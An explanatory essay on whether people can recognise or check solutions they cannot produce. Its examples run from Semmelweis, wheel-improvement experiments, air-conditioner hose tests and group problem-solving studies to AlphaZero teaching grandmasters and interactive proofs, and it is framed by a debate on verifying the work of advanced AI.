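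The same gap in knowledge led Semmelweis and his supporters to describe the danger badly. Their early reports blamed matter from corpses, so doctors whose hospitals did few autopsies but still had childbed fever thought the theory was refuted. Microbes from living patients can also cause the fever. Semmelweis began to suspect that living patients could be a source in the autumn of 1847, when eleven women died after doctors had examined them straight after a woman with a discharging tumour. He widened his theory to cover any decaying animal matter, but he did not publish his own full account until 1861, and he spent the following years abusing his opponents in open letters. Louis Pasteur identified streptococci in women with childbed fever in 1879, fourteen years after Semmelweis died.

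A doctor who tried the washing for himself might not have learned much either. A doctor attending twenty births has a 12% chance of seeing no deaths if 10% of mothers die, and a 77% chance if 1.3% die. So twenty births without a death would be only modest evidence that washing helped, and one death after washing might make him give it up for good. The benefit was large, but nobody could see it without counting hundreds of births and comparing them with births attended by doctors who hadn't washed.

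### A wheel that got faster

Boylston, Lind and Semmelweis each had some theory, so their cases can't show how far people would get with results alone. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tried to find out with an experiment in Lille, published in 2019. Students had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre sloping track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of twelve positions, giving 12⁴ or 20,736 possible arrangements.

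Two things determine the wheel's speed. It is easier to set spinning when the weights are close to the axle, which gives it a low moment of inertia. It also gets a better start if its centre of mass is above the axle and to one side, so that the wheel topples forwards at first. These conflict to some extent, because moving a weight outwards to get the better start also makes the wheel harder to spin.

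The students worked in fourteen chains of five. Each student had five tries and saw the speed after each one. The next student in the chain then received the last two arrangements and their speeds. The average speed on the final try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student in each chain to 145.7 for the fifth, which cut the descent from about 29 seconds to 25. The best possible speed was about 154 metres an hour.

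To measure understanding, the experimenters then showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel would be faster, or whether they would be equally fast. The first students in the chains scored an average of 4.60 out of ten and the fifth scored 4.47, while guessing would give about 3.3. Although the wheels had improved a lot along the chains, the last students could not predict which wheel would be faster any better than the first.

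In another fourteen chains, the students could also pass on a short written theory. Speeds rose at much the same rate as in the chains without theories. Only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about only one factor did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other, apparently because they had tried fewer kinds of wheel.

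Two other groups repeated the experiment and agreed about the wheel's speed but disagreed about participants' understanding. François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon built a copy of the wheel with a steel axle, wrote two longer tests of 24 questions each, removed the "no difference" option and added a control group who never used the wheel. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that understanding did improve along with the wheel.

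Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people. Wheel speeds rose again, and scores on the ten-pair test had no relation to speed. This time the experimenters also marked the written theories from 0 to 4. The theories improved over the first four generations, and people with faster wheels tended to write better theories. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the ten-pair test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

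That is a fair criticism of the test, but the theory scores have a weakness too. Each participant read the previous person's theory before writing their own, so someone could pass on a good explanation without understanding it. The correlation also doesn't show whether understanding made the wheels faster, or whether people with a fast wheel could describe it more accurately.

Olivier Morin, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, told Scientific American that the students' understanding, though imperfect, kept them away from arrangements that were bad in every respect (*Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*). Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues (2022) similarly argue, in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, that reasoning about how things work helps a technology to improve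 from one person to the next. Outside the laboratory, researchers asked bow-makers among the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, how their bows worked. The results suggest that sophisticated technology can develop without complete causal understanding, according to *Cultural evolution* (2021), a summary in the journal *Current Biology*. Both the bow-makers and the students in the wheel experiments had some understanding, but not a complete one.

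All three experiments also made it unusually easy to judge the outcome. A computer timed the wheel, the result appeared within a minute or so, only the weights had changed, and a bad arrangement had almost no consequences for the participant. Many of the Gothenburg participants did not notice at first that a real wheel stood in front of them, because they were watching the numbers on the screen. The experiments show that people can accumulate improvements they don't fully understand when they can reliably tell which changes are improvements, but Lind's navy had no test comparable to the timer.

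### Air conditioners that buyers like

Someone can also try something, find that it works, and still misjudge how good it is. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2022) looked up the best-rated new portable air conditioner on Amazon. It had 4.7 stars out of five, and only 4 of its 104 reviews gave it one star. Wentworth thinks it has a serious flaw that its buyers haven't noticed.

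The machine has one hose, which runs to the window. It takes in air from the room, cools some of it, and blows the rest out through the hose to carry the heat away. Warm air from outside then comes in through gaps around the house to replace the air that left. A machine with two hoses avoids this by drawing the air it heats from outdoors. Wentworth found no review that mentioned the problem, even among the one-star reviews. He accepts that the machine cools the room overall, but complains that it wastes so much of its cooling that buyers would pay for a second hose if they knew.

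Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disputed how much it wastes. He offered a formula:

share of cooling lost = (outdoor temperature − room temperature) ÷ (exhaust temperature − room temperature)

Each kilogram of exhaust air removes heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room, and the kilogram of outdoor air that replaces it brings heat back in proportion to how much hotter that air is than the room. If it is 100 °F (38 °C) outside, 70 °F in the room and 130 °F in the exhaust, the outdoor air brings back 30 ÷ 60, or half, of the heat removed. At 85 °F outside, it brings back a quarter. Christiano put the usual loss at 25–30%, which he thought many people would accept for a machine that was easier to set up.

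Wentworth then tested his own single-hose air conditioner with and without a second hose made of cardboard. He predicted that the gap between the outdoor and indoor temperatures would be at least 50% larger with two hoses, and probably about 100% larger. He reports in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) that the gap was 10% larger on the low fan setting (22.7 °F with two hoses against 20.6 °F with one) and 19% larger on the high one (22.2 °F against 18.7 °F). Both his prediction and Christiano's, of 33–43%, were too high.

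But with the machine off, the room was still 13.1 °F cooler than the air outside, perhaps because cooler rooms next door kept it cool. Much of the gap Wentworth had measured was therefore not due to the air conditioner. So he compared the room's temperature in each test with its temperature when the machine was off. On the high setting, one hose had cooled the room by 2.6 °F and two hoses by 5.1 °F, about twice as much, as he had expected. He warns readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he chose it after seeing the results.

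An equally natural correction is to subtract the 13.1 degrees from each of the other gaps, which makes the second hose about 60% better on the high setting and under 30% better on the low one. Neither correction is exact, because the evening had cooled to 82 °F by the time he ran the machine-off test, so one day's readings can support almost any figure from 10% to 100%.

Several readers objected to more than the arithmetic. One, an engineer, pointed out that the single-hose machine had done its job, since it had cooled the room to about 66 °F, colder than most people want. The engineer also argued that a second hose would cost more than the $20 Wentworth allowed, because a company would have to redesign the machine, find a larger box and persuade people who shop by price. Another reader found that only 3 of the 694 air conditioners listed by hose type on a large Dutch shopping site had two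 hoses, and took this as strong evidence that the market was giving people what they needed. But two-hose models would be just as rare if buyers couldn't tell the difference between the two types.

Christiano decided that he had made two errors that cancelled out. He had assumed too hot an exhaust and overlooked how the hose interacts with a house's existing leaks. After allowing for humidity, he raised his estimate of the loss to 35–40%. A factor of two is a loss of 50%, so the two men ended up closer than the tone of the argument suggests. They still disagree about whether an informed buyer would mind.

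Buyers cannot settle this from official ratings. According to *Preregistration*, in which Wentworth set out his test beforehand, the American energy rating gives 80% of its weight to a condition in which the outdoors is only 3 °F warmer than the room. By Christiano's formula, a second hose hardly matters in that condition. Professional testers have trouble too. Your Best Digs' *The Best Portable Air Conditioners* found little benefit from two hoses at 80–90 °F, but found that single-hose machines could heat the room in a heatwave above 95 °F. RTINGS, a product-testing company, says in *Find The Best Air Conditioner For Your Needs* that the best portable machines have efficient two-hose designs. Yet its *Whynter Elite ARC-122DS Air Conditioner Review* judges that two-hose machine about as mediocre as a Black+Decker rival, despite the Whynter's advantage on paper.

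Wentworth has not shown that the single-hose air conditioner is as bad as he first claimed, but he has a good case that owners would not discover its faults by using it. They feel the cold air they paid for and have no second machine running in an identical house for comparison. If the bedroom upstairs is stuffy, they will probably blame the weather. Even a disputed answer took about a dozen thermometers, a test with the machine off and a long argument about leaks. Wentworth expects that repeated trials in AI will likewise leave the problems that nobody notices.

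### When trying it is not enough

The owner of an air conditioner can at least switch it off safely. With other solutions, the most important part of the outcome comes late, is rare or affects somebody else.

Bitter manioc, a root that many people in the Amazon eat, releases cyanide unless the cook grates, washes and boils it over several days. A cook who skips some of these steps can still make food that tastes fine and makes nobody ill that week. Small doses cause damage that builds up over years, and a family that suffers it has no obvious reason to suspect the missing steps. A person therefore couldn't learn from a few meals that the full procedure is safe.

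Rare failures take many trials to detect. If something goes wrong once in every n uses, it takes about 3n uses to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen. For a treatment that kills one patient in 10,000, that means about 30,000 patients. A doctor who had given it to 500 people without a death could hardly tell whether it was that safe or ten times more dangerous. Sometimes a failure occurs only in unusual conditions, as with the single-hose machine in a heatwave, and no number of trials in ordinary weather will reveal it.

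DES, a synthetic hormone, combined several of these difficulties. From the 1940s doctors gave it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. It seemed to work because most of the women had healthy babies, though most would have had them without it. In 1953 a controlled trial in Chicago found that DES did not prevent miscarriage, but many doctors went on prescribing it. Then in 1971 doctors in Boston described eight young women with a rare vaginal cancer, seven of whose mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them. The cancer affects roughly one exposed daughter in a thousand and usually appears in her teens or twenties. No mother or doctor could have predicted it from how the pregnancy went.

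Some trials also cause changes that nobody can reverse. In 1935, government scientists released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were eating the sugar cane. The toads mostly ignored the beetles. They also poisoned many of the native animals that tried to eat them, and they have been spreading across Australia ever since.

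## Can an explanation supply the missing knowledge?

A good explanation could spare people a slow or dangerous trial. Yudkowsky's medieval observer gets no explanation, so the example proves less if a visitor could easily have explained the missing facts.

Psychologists have studied a small version of this situation by giving a group a problem that one member may solve and seeing whether the others accept the answer.

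### What the listeners must already know

In 1986 the American psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions that make an answer "demonstrable", meaning that somebody who has it can show the others that it is right:

1. The members of the group agree on a system of concepts, such as arithmetic or the meanings of English words.
2. They have enough information to solve the problem within that system.
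3. The members who got it wrong know enough about the system to recognise the right answer when somebody proposes it.
4. The member who got it right has the ability, motivation and time to show the others why.

The third condition requires knowledge of a particular system, so a dull listener can meet it where a brilliant one fails. That requirement gives the condition some content, though it may look circular to say that people will recognise the answer if they know enough to recognise it. The householder fails both this condition and the first because he and his visitor do not share a system in which pressure changes the boiling point. The visitor can try to fix both failures by teaching him, but the result then depends largely on whether the visitor is a decent teacher and has the time.

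Mathematical problems come closest to meeting all four conditions, and a group usually adopts the right answer to them if one member has it. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". In studies by Laughlin and others, groups usually needed two correct members before they adopted the right answer to questions on vocabulary, analogies and general knowledge.

Suppose one member of a quiz team remembers that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the rest think it is Sydney. She can't derive Canberra from anything they already accept, so she can only insist until somebody else remembers it too. *The more the merrier?*, a study of group size, similarly notes that when a problem is hard to demonstrate, people who couldn't solve it may not recognise the solution of somebody who did.

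If each member of a group of five independently has a 30% chance of knowing the answer, at least one will know it 83% of the time, but needing a second person who knows it lowers that to 47%. The householder is worse off than the quiz team, because nobody else in his village knows the missing facts either.

Even a group that shares a system can find it easier to see that an answer is wrong than that it is right. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) asked groups of four, and sets of four people working alone, to find a hidden rule from examples. The groups matched the best of the four individuals at rejecting rules that the evidence contradicted, but only the second-best at settling on correct ones. This is probably because a single example can refute a wrong rule, but the evidence so far may fit several other rules as well as the right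 one.

### Good arguments and confident people

A group may also accept the right answer because the person who has it sounds sure of it. In a 1997 experiment by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek, pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. In *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, Aramovich and Larson (2013) noted that few researchers had watched groups at work, so it was unclear how often correct members demonstrated their solutions. They found that confidence influenced the discussion more than correctness did, and that a lone member with the right answer might not mention it if unsure.

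Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, separated the effect of arguments from that of confidence by presenting the arguments in writing. In their study, 42 students in Paris were given three short problems, including this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Each student then read an earlier participant's argument, with no indication of how confident that person had been. Students who had the wrong answer and read a sound argument against it changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases. Students who had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one changed their minds in none of 35 cases.

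A second experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

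Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 switched after reading a sound argument, and 62 of those could then give a correct justification of their own. The people who had been most confident in the wrong answer were no less likely to switch. When Trouche and colleagues changed the puzzle so that the same argument no longer worked, only one person in 26 accepted it. The readers were evidently responding to the logic and not just to clever wording.

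In a third experiment, 22 groups of students in Neuchâtel discussed the puzzle face to face. In 11 of the groups, at least one member had already solved it alone. All 11 adopted the right answer, although in four of them the most confident member had been wrong. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a surprising answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers, which is close to describing a solution without explaining it.

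These results are encouraging, but Trouche and colleagues chose problems on which arguments had the best chance of beating confidence. Even so, more than half the people who read a sound argument on paper kept their wrong answer. Nobody in these experiments lacked a background fact. The readers could already add, and they knew that Linda must be either married or not, so the argument only had to show them what followed from what they knew. General-knowledge questions are closer to the householder's position. On those, the psychologist Asher Koriat found in 2012 that he could reproduce the outcome of a group discussion by weighting each member's answer by their confidence. People who can't check a claim seem to rely on how sure the speaker sounds.

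### Teaching grandmasters what a machine had learned

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became much stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. It had no human games to learn from, so it may have found ideas that people had missed. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of these ideas and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

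When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations, preferring one and rejecting the rest. Each position it looks at also produces thousands of numbers inside its neural network. The researchers looked for a set of weights, v, that would tell the preferred continuation from the rejected ones. At each step it had to satisfy

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where z⁺ is the list of internal numbers on the preferred line and z⁻ is the list on a rejected line. In words, the weighted total must be at least as high on the preferred line. (When the point of a plan was to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.) Many sets of weights can do this, so they took the one whose weights were smallest in total, which leaves most of them at zero. They called the result a concept.

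Most candidate concepts were useless because they were already familiar or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept, then checked whether it chose the right moves in new positions. They dropped 97.6% of the candidates when choosing a student version that did not already know the concept. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games.

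Each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines of play for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts to them verbally or told them which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
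| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The journal prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the 44% in the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), fits 7 of 16.)

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the position of Black's king, and several moves later White could give up the queen and still stand better. When shown the line, the grandmaster saw the point at once and called it clever. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the teaching, and solved two of the four new ones afterwards.

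Another concept, gaining space instead of hurrying to win back lost material, was not successfully conveyed. In the final test, a grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because Black had a reply that seemed to keep the extra material. In AlphaZero's analysis, this reply left Black's rook badly placed.

The sample is too small for the gains to prove much. Players improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If gains and losses were equally likely, there would still be about a one in 18 chance of eight or more gains among the ten concepts that changed. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But by the usual formula, thirteen whole-number changes with this average and this split have a standard error of at least 0.3. That makes the gain between two and three times its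 standard error, instead of the seven times implied by the reported figures.

The study also had no comparison group that practised on other difficult puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players this experienced are less prone to that effect. They call the study a proof of concept.

The grandmasters were about the best students anyone could find, and the researchers had picked concepts that a weaker program could learn. The grandmasters also knew every rule that AlphaZero's play depended on. The study therefore gives some reason to think that people can learn unfamiliar ideas from a machine far better than they are, but it doesn't test whether they would accept an unfamiliar fact about the world.

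### Satellite navigation for Isaac Newton

A puzzle about Linda can be explained in two sentences, but most modern machines rely on facts that rely on other facts. In 1714 the British Parliament offered a large prize for a way to find a ship's longitude, and Isaac Newton advised the committee that considered the question. If somebody had shown him the plans for satellite navigation, they would also have had to explain the facts it relies on, and the facts behind those.

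Newton would easily have followed the principle of satellite navigation, but he would have had trouble with the system's parts. A receiver measures how long a signal takes to arrive from each of several satellites, multiplies each time by the signal's speed to get a distance, and calculates its position from the distances. Newton had described how a body could circle the Earth without falling to the ground, and he knew that light takes several minutes to arrive from the Sun.

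The signals are radio waves, which are invisible, travel at the speed of light and pass through cloud. To see why such waves exist, he would have to learn how electricity and magnetism produce each other, which physicists worked out in the nineteenth century.

Radio waves cover 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so the satellites' clocks must agree to within a few billionths of a second. Newton told the committee that nobody had yet made a watch that kept good enough time at sea, and the best clocks on land were wrong by seconds a day. The satellites' clocks are so steady because atoms of the same kind all respond to radio waves of exactly the same frequency. To understand that, Newton would need to know that an atom can have only certain fixed energies, which is twentieth-century physics.

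The plans would also tell the builders to set each clock, before launch, to run slow by about 38 millionths of a second a day. This keeps the distances right, because a clock in that orbit gains that much on a clock on the ground. Newton would have expected it to make the distances wrong by 11 kilometres a day, which is how far light travels in that time. He had written in his *Principia* that true time flows evenly without regard to anything external. To accept this instruction, he would have to give up that belief as well as learn something new.

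Each fact in the chain also has to convince him. If he thought each of the three claims 70% likely on hearing it, and judged them separately, he would give only a 34% chance that all three were true. With ten such claims the figure would be under 3%. The real figure might be better than that, since a visitor who proved right about radio would have earned some credit on the subject of clocks. (A visitor who wanted to deceive him could offer explanations just as freely.)

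A good teacher could leave out much of the chain. In the 1880s Heinrich Hertz showed that a spark in one circuit could set off a spark in a separate loop of wire across the room, and Newton could have watched that without studying electricity first. He could also have kept two of the satellites' clocks side by side for a month and seen that they still agreed, without learning about atoms. To show that height affects a clock, the visitor could carry one up a mountain. At 3,000 metres it would gain roughly 28 billionths of a second a day on the one left at sea level.

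Teaching this way replaces some of the explanation with small trials, which is often worthwhile. But the trials need equipment that only the visitor can supply. If he brings only an explanation, Newton must either work through the physics or trust him.

### Could some solutions be beyond explaining?

Newton could presumably have learned all this with enough time. Whether every solution is like that is a matter of dispute.

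In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the British physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that can be explained. Given enough memory and time, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run. Deutsch holds that the human brain is a universal computer and that understanding something means running the right kind of program. In his view, another mind might have more memory or speed than ours, but we can add to both with paper and machines, so that mind could not have a kind of understanding that is closed to us. He thinks that supposing some of the world is permanently beyond our explanations is much like believing in the supernatural.

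The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. Children learn a language quickly from rather thin evidence. Chomsky argues that they can do this only because their minds are built to consider some grammars and ignore the rest, which would also make a very different kind of language hard or impossible for them to learn. He thinks the ability to form scientific theories works the same way. Without built-in limits, a mind would have nothing to guide it from a few observations to one theory instead of countless others, but those limits will probably also make it miss some true theories.

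Colin McGinn, a British philosopher, applied a similar idea to consciousness in 1989. He accepts that some natural property of the brain explains why we have experiences, but argues that we can never form a concept of it. Introspection reveals only the experiences themselves. We can also observe the brain, but we perceive only things arranged in space, and McGinn argues that theories built from those observations will use only spatial concepts. He allows that a different kind of mind might understand the property easily.

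The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from computing to understanding. A clerk with a pencil could carry out every instruction of a program without knowing what it was for, and Yudkowsky sets aside this kind of "understanding" as trivial. Deutsch can answer that the clerk isn't running the program as his own thinking, and that good explanations leave out most of the detail. For example, a person can understand why a kettle boils without following every molecule in it. This answer is strong when a short explanation exists, but nobody has shown that every working solution has one. If the shortest explanation took a thousand years to read, Deutsch could be right in principle, but the explanation wouldn't help the householder cool the house.

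Even if the mind has fixed limits, it doesn't follow that any particular question lies outside them. People have learned to work with curved space and with particles that have no definite position, though nothing in their evolution seems to have prepared them for either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also argued that other animals cannot understand the questions they fail to answer, whereas we understand McGinn's question. McGinn can reply that asking a question and answering it may take different abilities.

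Chomsky's best reply draws on Newton, who thought it absurd that one body could pull on another across empty space, even though his own theory of gravity seemed to require it. Later physicists learned to use the theory and stopped asking for the kind of explanation he had wanted. Chomsky argues that science gave up trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories.

The dispute is hard to settle by experiment. If a listener still doesn't understand after ten years of lessons, Deutsch can blame the lessons and McGinn can blame the listener's brain. McGinn's main examples, such as consciousness and free will, are also very different from a machine that cools a house.

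But a person may not need the kind of understanding that Chomsky thinks we lost. Someone can confirm each step of an explanation without understanding the whole well enough to say what each part contributes or what would happen if it changed. In Neuchâtel, for example, 55 of the 87 students belonged to groups that had the right answer after the discussion, but when all 87 then tried two new puzzles of the same kind alone, only 34 solved both. At least 21 of the 55 had therefore accepted an answer that they couldn't apply to both new puzzles.

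The navy needed that fuller understanding when it replaced its lemons with limes. But a listener can recognise a solution in advance just by following the steps, provided they believe each one and none is missing. Newton could have checked every step of the argument and agreed to set the clocks slow, yet still found it absurd that a clock would run faster in orbit.

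## Is checking a solution easier than finding one?

Newton would have needed years of physics to follow the argument for setting the clocks slow. Some other answers may take rare knowledge to find, but almost anyone can confirm them with what they already know.

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk about the number 2⁶⁷ − 1. According to a story that mathematicians have retold ever since, he did not speak. He worked out the number on the blackboard and got 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Then he multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, got the same result and sat down to applause. He told a colleague who asked that finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays.

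A schoolchild could repeat Cole's multiplication with 108 one-digit products and a lot of careful adding. To find the smaller factor by trying prime numbers in order, the child would need more than ten million divisions. Cole shortened his search with number theory. For example, every factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 is one more than a multiple of 134, so he could skip most candidates. The audience could see that he was right without knowing that fact.

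The French mathematician Édouard Lucas had already shown in 1876 that the number was not prime, but his test did not reveal any factors. Anyone who wanted to confirm his result had to understand why the test worked, while Cole's audience could check his factors just by multiplying them.

### Answers that come with a certificate

Computer scientists would call Cole's two factors a certificate, meaning extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer with little work. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Does this number have a factor between 1 and a billion?" is one such question.

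"Quickly" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so doubling the number of digits makes the check about four times as long. Trying every possible factor of an n-digit number takes up to about 10^(n/2) steps, so going from 20 digits to 40 makes the search ten billion times as long. Much faster methods of finding factors exist, but nobody has published one for ordinary computers that keeps the number of steps within a fixed power of n.

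A careful checker also can't be fooled by a false certificate, because two wrong factors will not multiply to the right number. The householder, however, could accept a blueprint with a valve the wrong way round without noticing the error.

The definition of NP requires short certificates only for "yes" answers. Suppose a salesman asks whether any route through fifty cities is shorter than 3,000 miles. If there is such a route, the route itself is the certificate. If there isn't, nobody knows of a short certificate that would always prove it. So a checker who receives no solution can't conclude that none exists.

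P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, but whether the two classes are the same is a famous open problem. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe they differ, and that even a proof that they were equal might not provide a method fast enough to use.

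### Questioning a stronger prover

A certificate is a fixed piece of text, but a checker can sometimes learn more by asking questions. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, developed the theory of interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power questions a prover whose power may be unlimited. The checker chooses its questions using coin tosses.

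Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls. Then he shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, she will always know. If they are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

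In an interactive proof, an honest prover will convince the checker of a true claim with high probability. No prover, however clever or dishonest, has more than a small probability of convincing him of a false one, and he can make that probability smaller by asking more questions. This works only if the prover cannot predict the checker's coin tosses.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. They include working out who wins certain board games under perfect play. A written certificate showing who wins might have to give a reply to every possible line of play, which could take more paper than there is in the world.

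The method behind Shamir's result makes the prover defend an enormous calculation one small piece at a time. Suppose the prover claims that a formula with 100 variables, added up over every way of setting each variable to 0 or 1, comes to a total S. The sum has about 10³⁰ terms, far too many for the checker. So he asks for the sum with the first variable left open, which is a short polynomial p(x), and confirms that

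p(0) + p(1) = S

The checker then picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify the value p(r), which is a sum over the 99 remaining variables. If S was false, the prover must have sent a false polynomial to make the two values add up to S. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so at a random r the false one almost certainly gives a false value, which the prover must then justify. After 100 rounds no variables remain to sum over, and the checker works out a single value of the formula himself. If each variable appears to at most the third power and he chooses from a billion numbers, the probability that he accepts a false S is at most 300 in a billion, or about one in three million.

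(Debate, the oversight method in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, takes its inspiration from these proofs.)

In all of these methods, the checker must already understand the specification, the exact statement of what the answer has to achieve. Cole's audience knew what it meant for two numbers to multiply to a third. The colour-blind man knows what it means to tell two balls apart, and he learns only that somebody can do it, not what red looks like.

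An interactive proof that the air conditioner would cool the householder's house would have to start from a formula for how fluids behave, and he would have to rely on the visitor for that formula. The proof would show that the machine works if real fluids follow the formula, but not whether they do.

### Advice without a shared language

In *Universal Semantic Communication I* (2008), the computer scientists Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan asked what someone could learn from a powerful stranger if, unlike the householder and his visitor, the two had no common language. Alice wants to answer yes-or-no questions of some fixed kind, and Bob may be able to help her. Juba and Sudan call Bob helpful if at least one efficient program would let Alice get the right answers from him, whatever the two have said to each other before. Alice doesn't know which program that is.

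Juba and Sudan's main theorem is that, for any problem among the hardest in PSPACE, a single strategy lets Alice get the right answers, with high probability, from every helpful Bob. The time she needs grows as a fixed power of the question's length, but the size of that power depends on Bob. Juba and Sudan also proved that no strategy works with every helpful Bob if the problem lies outside PSPACE.

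Alice tries short programs one after another, each a guess about how to talk to Bob. She uses each program to ask him for an interactive proof that the answer is "yes", and then for one that it is "no". She accepts an answer only if its proof succeeds. Most guesses produce gibberish, which harmlessly fails the check. Since Bob is helpful, she eventually reaches a program that works.

This search can take a very long time. If the shortest program that works is k bits long, Alice may have to try about 2ᵏ programs, which is about a million for 20 bits and too many to try for 100. She has no shortcut with some Bobs, such as one who ignores everybody until he hears a secret password.

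The theorem shows that Alice can learn whatever she can check by questioning Bob, even if they share no language. The converse, that she can learn only what she can check, applies when her method must work with every helpful Bob, including one who misleads her until she finds the right way to address him. If she had good reason to trust a particular Bob, she might learn things from him that she could not check.

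Juba and Sudan later worked with Oded Goldreich on goals other than answering questions. For such goals, Alice needs feedback that signals success when she finds a strategy that works, and never while she is failing. The householder can feel whether a room is cool, so in principle he could follow instructions from a visitor he barely understood and keep the ones that left the room cooler.

### Does practical work resemble factoring?

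Most practical problems don't come with an exact specification. Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, who argued about the single-hose air conditioner, also disagree about how easy it is to check practical work.

Yudkowsky argued that people could not verify the most important work an advanced AI might do for them. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) called this claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience of research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

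Christiano gave several examples when a reader asked for them. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains the evidence far more easily than they could have invented the theory. A customer can tell whether software is good if he can use it and the programmer explains it clearly and supplies tests. Verifying that a computer chip is good is much easier than building a good one.

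These examples are strong evidence that competent people can check work they could not have produced. But the checker in each already knows the field, can run the product, or has somebody to explain it. The householder with only a description has none of these advantages, so the examples are little evidence of what he could check.

Wentworth objected that thinking about P and NP gives people a false impression, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify. If P and NP differ, some of these problems are hard to solve, but that does not show how common problems with easily verified solutions are. He gave an example in which verification is much harder: anybody can write a program that eventually halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

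One program of this sort starts with the number 4, repeatedly rewrites it by a simple rule and subtracts one, and stops when it reaches zero. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that this process always ends, whatever the starting number. Starting from 4, the number of steps it takes is more than 120 million digits long. Someone who did not know Goodstein's theorem could watch the program for a lifetime and see no sign that it would stop.

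Christiano replied that a checker doesn't have to judge every possible answer. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one he can't follow, he can ask for a clearer one. Likewise, if he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one too close to six inches to judge, he can ask for a taller one.

Letting the checker send back whatever is unclear is a good answer to the halting example, which depends on his having to accept whatever he is given. The householder who follows this rule will never pay for a broken machine, but he will also turn away the air conditioner. The rule works well if the adviser can find another solution that is nearly as good and that the householder does understand, such as diverting the stream.

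Another reader pointed out that, for yes-or-no questions, checking an answer never has to be harder than finding it, because a checker who can solve the problem can ignore the certificate and solve it again. This does not help somebody who couldn't have solved the problem.

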